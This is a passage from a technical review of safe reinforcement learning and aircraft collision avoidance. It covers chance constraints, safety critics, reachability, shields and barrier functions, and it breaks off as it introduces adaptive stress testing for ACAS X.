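The first task was to steer a point to a fixed goal through a 10-by-10 area containing five obstacles. The reward was minus the squared distance to the goal, and touching an obstacle was a failure. The required probability of a safe run was 95%. Over five training sessions of 250,000 runs each, the share of safe runs settled close to 95% with both versions of the gradient. The version with the safety estimate reached that level faster and varied less between sessions. Its penalty settled at about 10, compared with about 20 for the other version. The safety estimate depended only on the distance to the nearest obstacle and had two learned parameters.

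Chen and colleagues then trained controllers with a range of fixed penalties, some on unsafe steps and some on unsafe runs, and tested each in 500 runs from random starting points. For the same share of safe runs, penalties on unsafe runs generally gave a higher return than penalties on unsafe steps. They found the same in a second area with one large obstacle and a less suitable type of controller. The theorem's bound tightened as safety increased in the first area but did not clearly do so in the second, where the problem was harder for the controller and λ was larger.

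A second experiment used a simulated lunar lander, which had to touch down on a pad and keep its speed below 0.9 throughout the descent, again with a probability of 95%. Each method produced ten controllers, each tested on 200 landings. The lander obeyed the speed limit in 84.3% of runs without a constraint and in 89.0% with a constraint on the count. Constraining the probability raised this to 93.3% with the first version of the gradient and 95.3% with the version that used the safety estimate. The latter version had almost the same return as the unconstrained lander.

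The comparison shows that training on the probability came closer to the target than constraining the count, with the settings Chen and colleagues used. It doesn't measure how much return is lost under the stricter limit. The lander with the constraint on the count failed in 11% of runs, so it must have averaged at least 0.11 unsafe steps per run, while the strict limit allows only 0.05. The theorem concerns the return lost by being safer than necessary, but this lander was less safe than the strict limit requires.

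They also tried two Safety Gym tasks. The table gives averages over ten controllers, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Method | Point: return | Point: safety | Car: return | Car: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.8 (5.2) | 80.6% (14.0) | 17.7 (2.9) | 79.9% (39.9) |
| Constraint on the count | 5.6 (5.9) | 89.4% (14.4) | 7.9 (7.4) | 89.4% (29.8) |
| Constraint on the probability | 6.8 (6.1) | 94.3% (5.3) | 14.6 (2.3) | 99.1% (2.0) |

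The constraint on the probability gave better averages on both tasks. The difference in return is small compared with the variation between controllers for Point, but clearer for Car. Chen and colleagues do not say whether safety in these two tasks is the share of safe runs or of safe steps, so the percentages may not be comparable with those for the lander.

### Staying near the limit throughout training

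Algorithms with an adjustable penalty can break the limit during training, which is a problem on real hardware or if someone stops the training early. In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) aimed for a method that returns a safe controller whenever it is stopped. They developed the idea further in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, which uses the robust safe gradient flow, a rule for changing the controller's parameters. The 2026 paper extends this approach to chance constraints and makes it work with PPO, one of the standard algorithms in the Safety Gym comparison.

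Let V(θ) be the amount by which the controller with parameters θ exceeds its limit. If the limit on failure probability is 5% and the controller fails in 3% of runs, V is −0.02. Let g be the change to the parameters that PPO would make if there were no limit. The rule selects the change ξ that is closest to g and meets a safety condition:

minimise ‖ξ − g‖² subject to αV + ∇V · ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0

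It then updates the parameters to θ + hξ, where h is the step size. The term ∇V · ξ is the predicted effect of the change on V. The term αV makes the permitted effect depend on how much room is left, and the last term keeps a margin for error, because the prediction is less reliable for larger changes.

With αh = 0.1, an update can use at most a tenth of the gap between the failure rate and the limit. Under a 5% limit, a controller that fails in 3% of runs may rise to at most 3.2%. If it fails in 9% of runs, the update must remove at least a tenth of the excess, which brings the failure rate down to 8.6% or lower. Constrained policy optimisation, by contrast, can use the whole gap in one update.

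The rule filters PPO updates. The learner makes an ordinary PPO update, then checks it against the safety condition. If the update passes, the learner keeps it. Otherwise, the learner uses a formula to calculate the nearest permitted change. If no change meets the condition, it ignores the reward and moves in the direction that reduces V.

With exact values for V and its gradient, and small enough steps, a controller that starts within the limit stays within it. In practice the learner has only estimates. Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability and a constant step size, the excess after t updates is at most

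c + (1 − αh)ᵗ × (V₀ − c)

where V₀ is the initial excess. An unsafe controller therefore approaches the level c, and a safe one never exceeds it. The level c depends on the errors in the estimates:

c = error in V + (error in the gradient of V)² / (2α(β − Lh))

where L measures how quickly the gradient of V can change. Sampling error shrinks as the learner collects more runs per update, but any systematic bias in the estimates remains.

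The bound is weak for the humanoid experiments, where α was 0.00002 and h was 0.5, so αh was 0.00001. The squatting task involved about 6,000 updates, after which the bound still allows a controller that starts out unsafe to keep about 94% of its initial excess. The bound also multiplies the squared error in the gradient by at least 25,000. For the drone, αh was 0.015, and the initial excess allowed by the bound becomes negligible within a few hundred updates. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed.

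### The limit that the robots trained with

Mestres and colleagues trained the robots with a limit on the number of unsafe steps, set strictly enough that meeting it also satisfies the chance constraint. The theory covers chance constraints, but they found that training with one directly tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal was too sparse. They also smoothed the cost, which gave the robots an incentive to keep away from the edge of the safe region.

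They also discounted the cost, which weakens the link between the count and the probability. If the discounted count is within its limit, the failure probability is guaranteed to be at most

δ × (1 − γⁿ) / (n(1 − γ)γⁿ⁻¹)

When γ = 1, this equals δ. The next table applies the formula to the experiments, which used γ = 0.99 and 10-second runs.

| | Humanoid | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Intended limit δ | 10% | 5% |
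| Steps per run | 500 | 1,000 |
| Guaranteed limit at γ = 0.99 | 299% | over 11,000% |
| Guaranteed limit at γ = 0.999 | 13% | 8.6% |

A probability can't exceed 100%, so the discounted limit guarantees nothing about the failure probability in either experiment. The controllers may still be much safer than the calculated bound, because the formula assumes the worst case, in which the unsafe steps come at the very end of the run. Mestres and colleagues give a correction that restores the guarantee by tightening the limit on the count. The limit would have to be about 30 times stricter for the humanoid and about 2,300 times stricter for the drone. They chose to discount because it worked better in practice.

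### Training the humanoid and the drone

Mestres and colleagues trained the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with many joints, in simulation for three tasks. While walking, it had to keep its base at least 0.67 metres above the ground, limit its roll to 0.35 radians and its pitch to 0.5 radians, and keep its centre of pressure within the area its feet supported. While squatting, it had to keep its base at least 0.4 metres high. While crawling, it had to keep both its base and its head below 0.2 metres, and the learner approached this limit gradually from 0.3 metres.

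The Crazyflie, a small drone, had to fly to a target that moved every five seconds and keep at least 0.1 metres away from obstacles and the edge of the arena. Some obstacles moved at random, and others headed towards the drone.

Mestres and colleagues trained five controllers for each task and measured the share of runs with at least one unsafe step. In all four tasks, this share was lower with the safety filter than with PPO alone, and the reward was similar. For squatting, the filter was also safer than two other constrained methods. It earned more reward than constrained policy optimisation and about the same as PPO with a Lagrange multiplier.

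PPO with a well-chosen penalty for unsafe steps performed about as well as the filter in the squatting task. With the filter, the designer doesn't have to find this penalty, which varies greatly between tasks. For the drone, PPO already included penalties for approaching obstacles, and larger ones made training unstable. Mestres and colleagues report that the filter's own settings needed little tuning for the drone, but α was 5,000 times larger there than for the humanoid.

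### What the hardware runs can show

Mestres and colleagues trained the controllers in simulation and ran them on the real robots without further training. To prepare the controllers for this, they randomly varied the simulated conditions, including friction and sensor errors for the humanoid and drag and command delays for the drone. They report that they deployed the whole-body controllers on a real G1, and that the real Crazyflie avoided obstacles and stayed inside its arena. They do not report how many hardware runs they made or how many failed, so the results do not give a hardware failure rate for either robot.

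Mestres and colleagues list the ways in which their experiments depart from the theory. The learner collected fewer runs per update than the proof requires and used larger step sizes than it allows. The number of runs required grows with the number of parameters, and the squatting controller's network has about 164,000 in the connections between its hidden layers alone. Each update used 4,096 simulated robots for 24 steps, which is about half a second of a 10-second run. The estimates of V and its gradient were also biased, because the learner used approximate value functions, made several PPO steps per update and omitted some discounting. Mestres and colleagues have no tight bounds on these biases. In the crawling task, the height limit changes, and the analysis applies only to updates made under the same limit.

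Even if the experiments had met every assumption, the guarantee would cover only the disturbances in the simulator.

A few successful hardware runs are still useful evidence that a controller works outside the simulator. A controller that fails in half of its runs has only a 3% chance of completing five in a row. But one that fails in 10% of runs, the limit for the humanoid, has a 59% chance, and one that fails in 20% has a 33% chance. Five successes therefore can't distinguish a controller that meets the limit from one that fails twice as often as allowed.

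An engineer would need 29 consecutive successes to show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 10%, and 59 to show that it is below the drone's 5% limit. These runs would have to be independent and cover the starting positions, floors and obstacles the robot will meet in use, because repeating one easy manoeuvre 59 times provides good evidence only about that manoeuvre.

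## Robots that learn to predict their own failures

The humanoid and the drone learned in a simulator, but when a robot learns on real hardware, failures during training matter too. In 2020 two groups tried to reduce these failures with a *safety critic*, a neural network that estimates how likely failure is after a given action in a given state. The program checks the estimate before each action and replaces any action that looks too risky. The feed-tank learner had estimated the same probability, but it weighed risk against return and never blocked an action.

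Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, let a robot practise where failures are harmless before it starts the real task. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, skipped this practice and trained the critic, which predicts failures, to overestimate their likelihood.

### Estimating the risk one step at a time

The critic in *Learning to be Safe* learns from the equation

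Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ × E[Q(s′, a′)]

where I(s) is 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the controller takes there. Apart from the discount factor, it matches the feed-tank learner's equation for risk. Such an equation, which expresses a long-run quantity through its value one step later, is a Bellman equation. Leaving out discounting, suppose that a walking robot stumbles on one step in ten, and that its risk of falling is 40% after a stumble and 2% otherwise. The risk of taking the step is then 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.02, or 5.8%.

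Outside failure states, the right-hand side contains only other estimates, and until the robot has failed, these all derive from the network's arbitrary starting values. Bharadhwaj and colleagues accept that a robot with only a yes-or-no failure signal has to fail a few times before it can learn to avoid failure.

Rare failures make the estimates unreliable. If an action causes a fall once in 1,000 tries, there is an 82% chance that 200 tries include no falls, which would make the action look safe. Choosing the action with the lowest estimate makes the error worse. If ten actions each have a 5% risk of failure and the robot has tried each of them 20 times, there is a 99% chance that at least one has never failed, and the program will pick an action whose estimated risk is zero.

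### Practising where falls are allowed

Srinivasan and colleagues tested their method on three simulated tasks. In the "drunk spider" task, a point that moves unsteadily has to reach a goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or taking a longer way round. A four-legged robot called Minitaur practises walking at 0.3 metres per second and then has to learn to walk at 0.4. A robotic hand practises turning a cube by a quarter turn and then has to turn it an eighth of a turn further. Landing in the lava, falling over or dropping the cube ends the run.

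Before each step, the program draws several actions from the controller and discards those whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold, 10% by default. It then picks one of the rest, favouring those the controller is more likely to choose. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. In the experiments, these last-resort actions typically steadied the robot but limited the reward it could earn in the rest of the run. During practice, the program picks actions just below the threshold, which gives the critic more data about where the danger begins.

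The risk of an action depends on what the robot does next. A careful step onto the bridge is safe if more careful steps follow, but early in training the next steps are random. A critic that learned from all the recorded data would therefore rate the careful step as dangerous. To avoid this, the critic learns from recent runs in which the program was already blocking risky actions.

While learning the new task, the spider fell into the lava in only 1% of runs. Minitaur fell about 5% of the time, and about three times as often with soft actor-critic, the same learning algorithm without a safety critic. The hand dropped the cube less often than with any other method, although it became better at turning the cube with soft actor-critic. The comparison also included constrained policy optimisation and a version of Geibel and Wysotzki's risk penalty, and all the methods had the same practice.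 These rates leave out failures during practice, which lasted between 50,000 and a million steps, so the method is beneficial only if those failures do little harm.

The threshold also controlled how much risk the robot took. At 5% the spider went round the lava, and at 20% it crossed the bridge.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that blocking keeps the discounted failure probability below the threshold, but the proof needs strong assumptions that they do not make in their experiments. The critic must be exact, practice must have covered every state and action that the robot meets later, and every safe state must offer an action that can lead to another safe state. They also assume that any action that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above the threshold, which excludes the rare failures that are hardest to learn about. At a threshold of 10%, for example, a step with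 a 3% chance of a fatal slip violates this assumption.

The critic also underestimates the risk of falls that are more than a few steps away. At the default discount factor of 0.7, a fall that is certain to happen seven steps later has an estimated risk of 0.7⁷, or about 8%, which is below the 10% threshold for blocking an action. A robot that needs more than six steps to recover its balance could therefore be unable to avoid falling by the time the program blocks anything.

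### Overestimating the danger on purpose

Bharadhwaj and colleagues used five simulated tasks. In two of them, a point or a car must cross a maze with traps. The agent starts with 25 units of health, loses one for every step inside a trap and fails when none are left. In two others, a robot arm pushes a block across a table and fails if the block topples or leaves a marked rectangle. In the last, the four-legged robot Laikago must walk as fast as possible without falling, starting from a controller that can already stand. Failure ends the run in every task, as it did in the feed tank.

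The critic minimises a quantity with two parts:

½ × (error in the Bellman equation)² − α × (average estimate for the controller's actions − average estimate for recorded actions)

Minimising the second part raises the estimates for actions the current controller would choose and lowers them for actions in the recorded data. The two effects cancel when the controller repeats what it has done before, but the estimate ends up too high when it tries something new. The method reverses conservative Q-learning, which keeps estimates of return low for unfamiliar actions.

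An action with few tries and no recorded failures therefore no longer looks like the safest choice. More of the program's mistakes are now cautious ones, such as blocking a safe action, which reduce reward but don't damage the robot. If the estimates are much too high, no action passes, and the program would never move if it kept waiting for one. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore have it stop after 100 draws and take the action with the lowest estimate.

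They set the threshold for a single action from the permitted failure probability χ and the failure rate in the previous round of training:

threshold = (1 − γ) × (χ − previous failure rate)

With χ at 3%, a previous rate of 1% and γ = 0.99, an action passes only if its estimated risk is at most 0.02%. If the previous rate was above 3%, the threshold is negative. No probability can meet it, so the program takes the least risky action it has sampled.

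The method reduced the rate of failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods for safe exploration, while earning similar or higher rewards. The comparison included constrained policy optimisation, an unconstrained learner, the same learner with a penalty of 10 for failure, and a method that uses 20 critics to estimate uncertainty about the risk. Constrained policy optimisation and the 20-critic method also eventually came close to zero failures per run, but the overestimating critic reached that level much earlier. The paper shows failures as curves averaged over four training sessions and does not list totals.

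Even with χ set to zero, the robots failed quite often at first because the critic was still inaccurate. After about 500 runs, the average failure rate fell below the specified limit. The robots took longer to learn their tasks under a stricter limit. In the car task, giving the critic 1,000 recorded steps marked as inside or outside a trap reduced failures considerably, so a little prior data can prevent some early failures.

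Theory gives less assurance than these results. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each new controller fails with a probability of at most

χ + sampling error − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) × γε/(1 − γ)²

where Δ is the average overestimate. The last term is the same as in the guarantee for constrained policy optimisation, with δ the size of the trust region and ε the largest effect of the new action choices on future risk. Overestimation is supposed to cancel this term. At the settings in the experiments, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, cancelling it in the worst case would take an overestimate of about 28. The critic's estimates can't exceed 1.

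### A separate penalty for every state

Both 2020 methods also train the controller towards safer actions using an adjustable penalty that has the same value in every state. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that such a penalty makes a controller too cautious in safe states and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. They train a second network to give a penalty λ(x) for each state x, so that the limit applies to each state separately instead of to an average.

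Earlier networks of this kind caused large swings during training. An increase in the penalty beside a hazard spreads to safe states nearby, and when the robot changes its route, the network can lose the correct penalties for dangerous places that it no longer visits. Zhang and colleagues first calculate a target for each state,

target = max{λ(x) + ρ(F(x) − d), 0}

and then fit the network to these targets. F(x) is the discounted number of unsafe steps expected from x, d is the limit, which they set to 0.1 by default, and ρ sets the size of the change. If λ is 0.5 and ρ is 2, the target is 0.7 beside an obstacle where F is 0.2, and 0.3 on open floor where F is 0. An additional penalty, which grows with the square of the violation, acts immediately while the network catches up.

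On eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the method had the best overall combination of return and cost among the algorithms tested, and its training was steadier. The learned penalties around obstacles increased as a robot drove faster, which makes physical sense because a faster robot needs more room to brake. Zhang and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the best controller that is safe from every starting state. The proof assumes that the networks can represent every function exactly, that return is concave in the controller and that cost is convex in it. Neural-network controllers generally do not meet these conditions.

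### The smallest margin along the way

A yes-or-no failure signal is zero at almost every step, but a robot can often measure how close it is to failure. *Reachability* methods, which come from control theory, use a safety margin g(s) that is positive in safe states and negative in failure states, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. They judge a path by its smallest margin. In a system without randomness, the value of a state is the best smallest margin that any controller can achieve from there:

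V(s) = max over controllers of min over t of g(sₜ)

It satisfies a Bellman equation with a minimum in place of the usual sum:

V(s) = min{g(s), max over actions of V(s′)}

The table compares two paths past a pillar. The margin is the distance in metres between the robot and the nearest obstacle, and a negative margin means they overlap.

| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
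| Across the open floor | 2.0 | −0.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 | −0.1 |
| Along a narrow corridor | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

A learner that added up the margins would choose the open floor, where the robot hits the pillar at step 2. For a robot committed to that path, the value at step 3 is 2.0. At step 2 it is min{−0.1, 2.0} = −0.1, and at step 1 it is min{2.0, −0.1} = −0.1. The value is therefore negative from step 1, however much space the robot has after the collision.

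A count of collisions would also rule out the open floor. But the count is zero for every collision-free path, whether the robot clears the pillar by 40 centimetres or by 1 centimetre. The smallest margin distinguishes these paths, so a learner can improve from near misses without a crash. Someone has to define the margin first, which is easy for a distance and harder for a block about to topple.

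The states with a value of zero or more form the viability kernel. If disturbances act on the system, a reachability calculation assumes the worst one at every step. If the model is exact and the disturbances have a known size limit, a value of zero or more guarantees that a controller can keep the system safe. A learned value only approximates this guarantee, and the guarantee doesn't cover normally distributed disturbances because they have no size limit.

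The smallest margin in each run, averaged over all runs, does not determine the probability of failure. A controller that fails in 1% of runs, with a smallest margin of −0.1 in those runs and 0.5 in the rest, averages 0.494. That is higher than the average for a controller that always keeps a margin of 0.4 and never fails.

### A certificate for the probability of success

Pan and colleagues use nested minima and maxima to obtain a bound on a probability. Their robots have to reach a goal without first entering an unsafe state. The value satisfies

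V(x) = max{h(x), min{g(x), γE[V(x′)]}}

where h is M in unsafe states and −M elsewhere, while g is −M at the goal and positive everywhere else. They prove that, if V(x) is negative, the robot succeeds from x with a probability of at least −V(x)/M. They call a function that gives such a lower bound a *reach-avoid probability certificate*.

Discounting weakens the certificate for distant goals. With M = 1 and γ = 0.99, a robot that is certain to succeed gets a guarantee of 82% if the goal is 20 steps away, but only 37% if it is 100 steps away. To correct for this, the training algorithm divides by the average discount in successful runs and uses the result. This restores the full 100% in the example, but it is an estimate, not a guaranteed bound.

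Away from the goal, g can vary with the robot's position, so the learner gets information even from runs that never reach it. Pan and colleagues compared this with an equation that gives a signal only at the goal, giving both the same amount of training. The table shows how often the robot reached the goal.

| Task | Signal only at the goal | Signal away from the goal too |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 44% | 80% |
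| Hopper | 32% | 94% |
| Point robot | 45% | 78% |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 47% | 88% |

The method also did better than RC-PPO, an earlier reachability method for systems without randomness. With the same amount of training, the newer method reached the goal in 78% of runs with the point robot, compared with 62% for RC-PPO, and in 89% of runs with the aircraft, compared with 74%. Pan and colleagues required a success probability of only 50% in training, so the experiments do not test the very low failure rates that safety-critical equipment needs.

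### Shields that leave room for some risk

A *shield* restricts the actions that a controller may take. The classic kind uses a model of the environment to identify and block actions that could break a safety rule. It works from the start of training because it does not depend on what the controller has learned, but it is only as reliable as the model. The 2020 safety critics work similarly but use a learned estimate instead of the model.

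A shield that blocks every dangerous action is too strict when the designer permits some risk. In the room with two routes, it would rule out the coin toss, the best choice under a 1% limit on falls. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) therefore applies the shield to the probabilities of the actions. The robot keeps a budget for the expected cost of the rest of the run. A learned critic estimates the lowest cost that can follow each action, and a backup controller always chooses the action with the lowest estimate.

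If the controller's plan would exceed the budget, the shield mixes in the backup action with probability

(planned cost − budget) / (planned cost − cost of backup)

Suppose the controller always proposes the short route at the fork in the room. With no discounting, the planned cost is 0.02, the budget is 0.01, and the backup, which takes the long route, has a cost of 0. The formula gives 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, which is the coin toss between the two routes.

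Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the expected discounted cost exceeds the budget by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions. The bound requires no model and also holds during training. But at γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 allows an excess of 2. That might be acceptable for a budget of 10 unsafe steps. If the only cost is 1 for a failure that ends the run, the total can never exceed 1, so the bound doesn't rule out a robot that fails every time. A critic trained on few failures could easily be wrong by more than 0.01 for some state and action.

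In tests on six Safety Gymnasium tasks, the method stayed within its cost limit throughout training on the two speed-limit tasks, and after a few steps on the two tasks in which a robot drives in circles. The two tasks with goals and hazards were harder. In the car version, the average cost was below the limit, but the variation between the three training sessions extended above it. In the point version, the robot earned less reward than with constrained policy optimisation. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield allows the best controller, but their proof covers only environments without randomness.

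### Barrier functions and planning ahead

A *control barrier function* h(s) is positive inside a safe region and negative outside it. In a system with random disturbances, the controller has to choose actions that satisfy

E[h(next state)] ≥ κh(present state)

With κ = 0.95, the expected value may shrink by at most 5% per step, so the robot must approach the edge of the region more and more slowly. This turns long-run safety into a rule for single steps. A suitable function h is hard to find, and many earlier methods assumed that the designer already had one.

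Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learn the barrier function h and a model of how the robot moves. At every step, their program uses the model to simulate many sequences of 25 or 40 actions. If a sequence breaks the barrier rule, the program replaces its opening actions with ones from a safe sequence. It then carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again, a method called model predictive control. If five attempts produce no safe plan, the program ignores the reward and looks for the actions that best restore the safety margin.

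The robot can learn where the danger is without crashing. A laser scanner measures the distances to nearby obstacles, and the program uses these distances to label surrounding positions as safe or unsafe. Kaypak and colleagues tested the method on three simulated vehicles that had to follow a circular path or drive to a goal among obstacles. They report that it outperformed the baseline methods.

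They also derive a new upper bound on the probability of leaving the safe region within K steps. The bound requires limits on the variance of the disturbances and on how often they cause large drops in h, but the disturbances themselves can be unbounded. The barrier rule must still hold under the robot's real dynamics at every step, so the planned safety margin must exceed the effect of any model error. The learned safe region must also lie entirely inside the true one.

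The limit weakens as K grows, because it depends on the guaranteed part of the original margin, κᴷh(s₀). At κ = 0.95, the value used in the experiments, that part falls to 28% of the margin after 25 steps, 0.6% after 100 and almost zero after 1,000. Each run on the circular path lasts 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds, and over a full run the calculated limit on the probability of leaving the safe region is 100%, even if every assumption holds.

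## Aircraft collision avoidance: optimised by cost, judged by risk

An airliner cannot learn to avoid other aircraft by trial and error, so the designers of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) started from a model of how aircraft and pilots behave. ACAS X is a family of systems that track nearby aircraft and, in the last minute before a possible collision, tell the pilot how to avoid it, usually by climbing, descending or levelling off. A computer works out the best advice for every situation in the model by dynamic programming. Because this involves no trial and error, ACAS X is not reinforcement learning in the strict sense, but it solves the same kind of problem, which is to minimise a cumulative cost in a Markov decision process. Regulators, however, judge the result largely by the probability of a specific event.

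Airliners have carried an older system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), since the 1990s. It uses hand-written rules to project both aircraft along straight lines and look for the mildest climb or descent that keeps them apart. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that changing one rule can alter both the collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict. TCAS also works poorly when pilots do not behave as its designers assumed. In 2002 two airliners collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed instructions from air traffic control that contradicted TCAS. The rules did not allow TCAS to reverse its advice to the other crew.

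### The price of a near collision

A *near mid-air collision* occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten of these events is an actual collision. Testers count near collisions so that they can treat each aircraft as a point and ignore its shape.

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, published these costs for an early research prototype, not the system now in service:

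| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 |
| First alert to the pilot | 0.01 |
| Strengthening the advice | 0.009 |
| Reversing the advice | 0.01 |
| Each second without an alert | −0.0001 |

They chose the figures "somewhat arbitrarily" but gave alerts a low cost compared with collisions. All the costs go into a single total, so the figure of 1 acts as a penalty for failure, as in the two-state example. An alert has the same cost as a 1% chance of a near collision, so roughly speaking, it is worth giving only if it lowers that chance by at least one percentage point.

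The prototype describes an encounter by the difference in altitude, the two vertical speeds, the number of seconds until the aircraft pass each other, and the current advice. A grid over these variables has 8.7 million states. The calculation starts at the moment when the aircraft pass, where the cost is 1 if they are within 100 feet vertically and 0 if they are not. It then works backwards one second at a time:

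Jₖ(s) = min over actions of [C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) Jₖ₋₁(s′)]

where Jₖ(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s with k seconds left, and C(s, a) is the immediate cost of the action. Suppose that in some state the chance of a near collision is 5% without an alert and 2% with an instruction to climb. Staying silent costs 0.05 and the instruction costs 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03, so climbing is the better action. The calculation for the states one second earlier then uses 0.03 as the cost of arriving in this one. The whole table took less than a minute on a single processor core.

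In flight, the sensors measure the state imprecisely. Once a second, ACAS X averages the costs in the table for each action over the states the aircraft might be in, weighted by probability, and selects the action with the lowest average. The designers add some further costs at this stage, for example to discourage descents near the ground.

The optimised table delays an alert when the aircraft are at nearly the same altitude but still far apart, until it is clearer which one will end up higher. This surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. The prototype also gives no new alert in the last five seconds before a collision, because its model assumes that pilots take exactly five seconds to respond. In that model, an alert this late cannot prevent the collision and only adds to the cost. A real pilot might react sooner, and if the model allows for this, the table recommends alerts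 closer to the collision.

### Tuning the costs

The costs determine the probability of a near collision only indirectly, so the designers have to search for costs that make it acceptable. They choose a set of costs, compute the table, simulate many encounters and count the near collisions and alerts. They can lower the cost of an alert if there are too many near collisions, or raise it if there are too many alerts. Constrained learners adjust their penalty in a similar way, but here people choose the changes.

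Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos varied the cost of an alert from 0 to 1 and plotted the share of encounters that were safe against the share that had an alert. A designer can use such a curve to find the lowest alert rate for a required level of safety. The table shows results for encounters simulated from a statistical model of nine months of radar recordings. The robust version assumes the worst of three levels of random vertical movement at every step.

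| System | Cost of an alert | Encounters with a near collision | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | – | 1.13% | 92.9% |
| Prototype | 0.01 | 0.09% | 93.2% |
| Robust prototype | 0.01 | 0.03% | 96.3% |
| Robust prototype | 0.10 | 0.29% | 83.1% |

Raising the penalty for alerts tenfold reduced alerts by about a seventh but made near collisions ten times as frequent. Even so, the robust prototype had only a quarter as many near collisions as TCAS.

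*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes six rounds of testing and retuning for the real system, and Katz and colleagues report that tuning took 15 months. The tests included more than 100,000 recorded encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert, random encounters from a model of US airspace, simulations of particular procedures, and rare encounters that are hard to resolve. After each round, a team of experts compared the results with TCAS and with the design goals and decided what to change.

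The tests also showed that the model used for the optimisation did not represent approaches to parallel runways, where aircraft fly close together but are rarely in danger. ACAS X issued 2,783 more alerts than TCAS on these approaches.

### The risk ratio

Aviation authorities compare collision avoidance systems by their *risk ratio*:

risk ratio = P(near collision with the system) / P(near collision without it)

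The risk ratio is the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it, and testers estimate both from the same set of encounters. Suppose that 1,000 encounters would end in a near collision if neither aircraft had a system. In a safety analysis of TCAS version 7.1, MIT Lincoln Laboratory found a risk ratio of 1.59% when both crews followed the advice, so about 16 near collisions would remain. The ratio rose to 9.61% if one crew ignored the advice, leaving about 96, and to 12.29% if the other aircraft had no TCAS, leaving about 123. With the same software, one unresponsive crew therefore multiplies the remaining risk by about six.

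A system with a ratio below 1 can still cause near collisions through its own advice. The numerator includes them, but the ratio stays below 1 if the system prevents more than it causes. The ratio also doesn't depend on how often encounters occur, so converting it into a rate of near collisions per flight hour requires a separate estimate of the rate without the system.

In the 2012 tests, the risk ratio was 0.0480 for ACAS X and 0.0896 for TCAS. That is a reduction of 46%, although the article gives it as 47% in one place and 54% in another. ACAS X also issued 40% fewer alerts.

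### Why the total cost is not enough

An earlier test shows why the designers cannot judge safety by the cost that the computer minimises. In one million simulated head-on encounters, the 2011 prototype had 3 near collisions and TCAS had 169. The prototype also issued fewer alerts, 690,406 against 994,317. With the published weights, and ignoring the small reward for silence, alerts, strengthenings and reversals added 0.0078 per encounter to the prototype's cost, while near collisions added 0.000003. Fifty times as many near collisions would have raised the total by only about 2%.

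The fiftyfold advantage over TCAS is a poor guide to performance in real airspace, because the test encounters came from the same model that the designers used to compute the table. Later comparisons used other encounter sets and a more mature version, ACAS Xa, the direct replacement for TCAS. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the following results from studies at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. LLCEM is a model of encounters in US airspace based on radar data, and SAVAL and SA01 are two other encounter sets.

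| Encounter set | Simulated encounters | Near collisions per 10,000, TCAS | Near collisions per 10,000, ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 411 | 187 | 54% |

ACAS Xa was safer than TCAS in all three encounter sets. The size of the improvement varied between sets, but the absolute risk varied much more. With TCAS, an encounter in SA01 was almost 200 times as likely to end in a near collision as one in LLCEM. In a further set of 293,101 encounters, ACAS Xa cut alerts by 52%, from 252,656 to 121,267, and reversals from 1,029 to 556.

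Air traffic differs between regions, which is one reason to repeat the comparison elsewhere. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report*, written for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, compared a revised ACAS Xa with TCAS in simulated European encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours.

Flight tests could never supply this much evidence. The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major tests, which helped them check the simulators and find faults. The encounters were not random, because test pilots have to keep a safe distance throughout. Even if they had been, 279 without a failure would show only that the failure probability was below about 1%. A nine-month trial on ordinary flights across the United States then tested whether the alerts were acceptable, and led to changes in the traffic warnings and the tracking software.

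### Searching for the most likely collision

Random simulations can estimate how often a system fails, but they produce few examples of rare failures to study. Lee and colleagues, who helped to validate ACAS X while it was under development, used reinforcement learning to find such examples. In *adaptive stress testing*, the learner controls the surroundings of the system under test. Here it influenced how the pilots flew when they were not following advice. Its reward has three parts:

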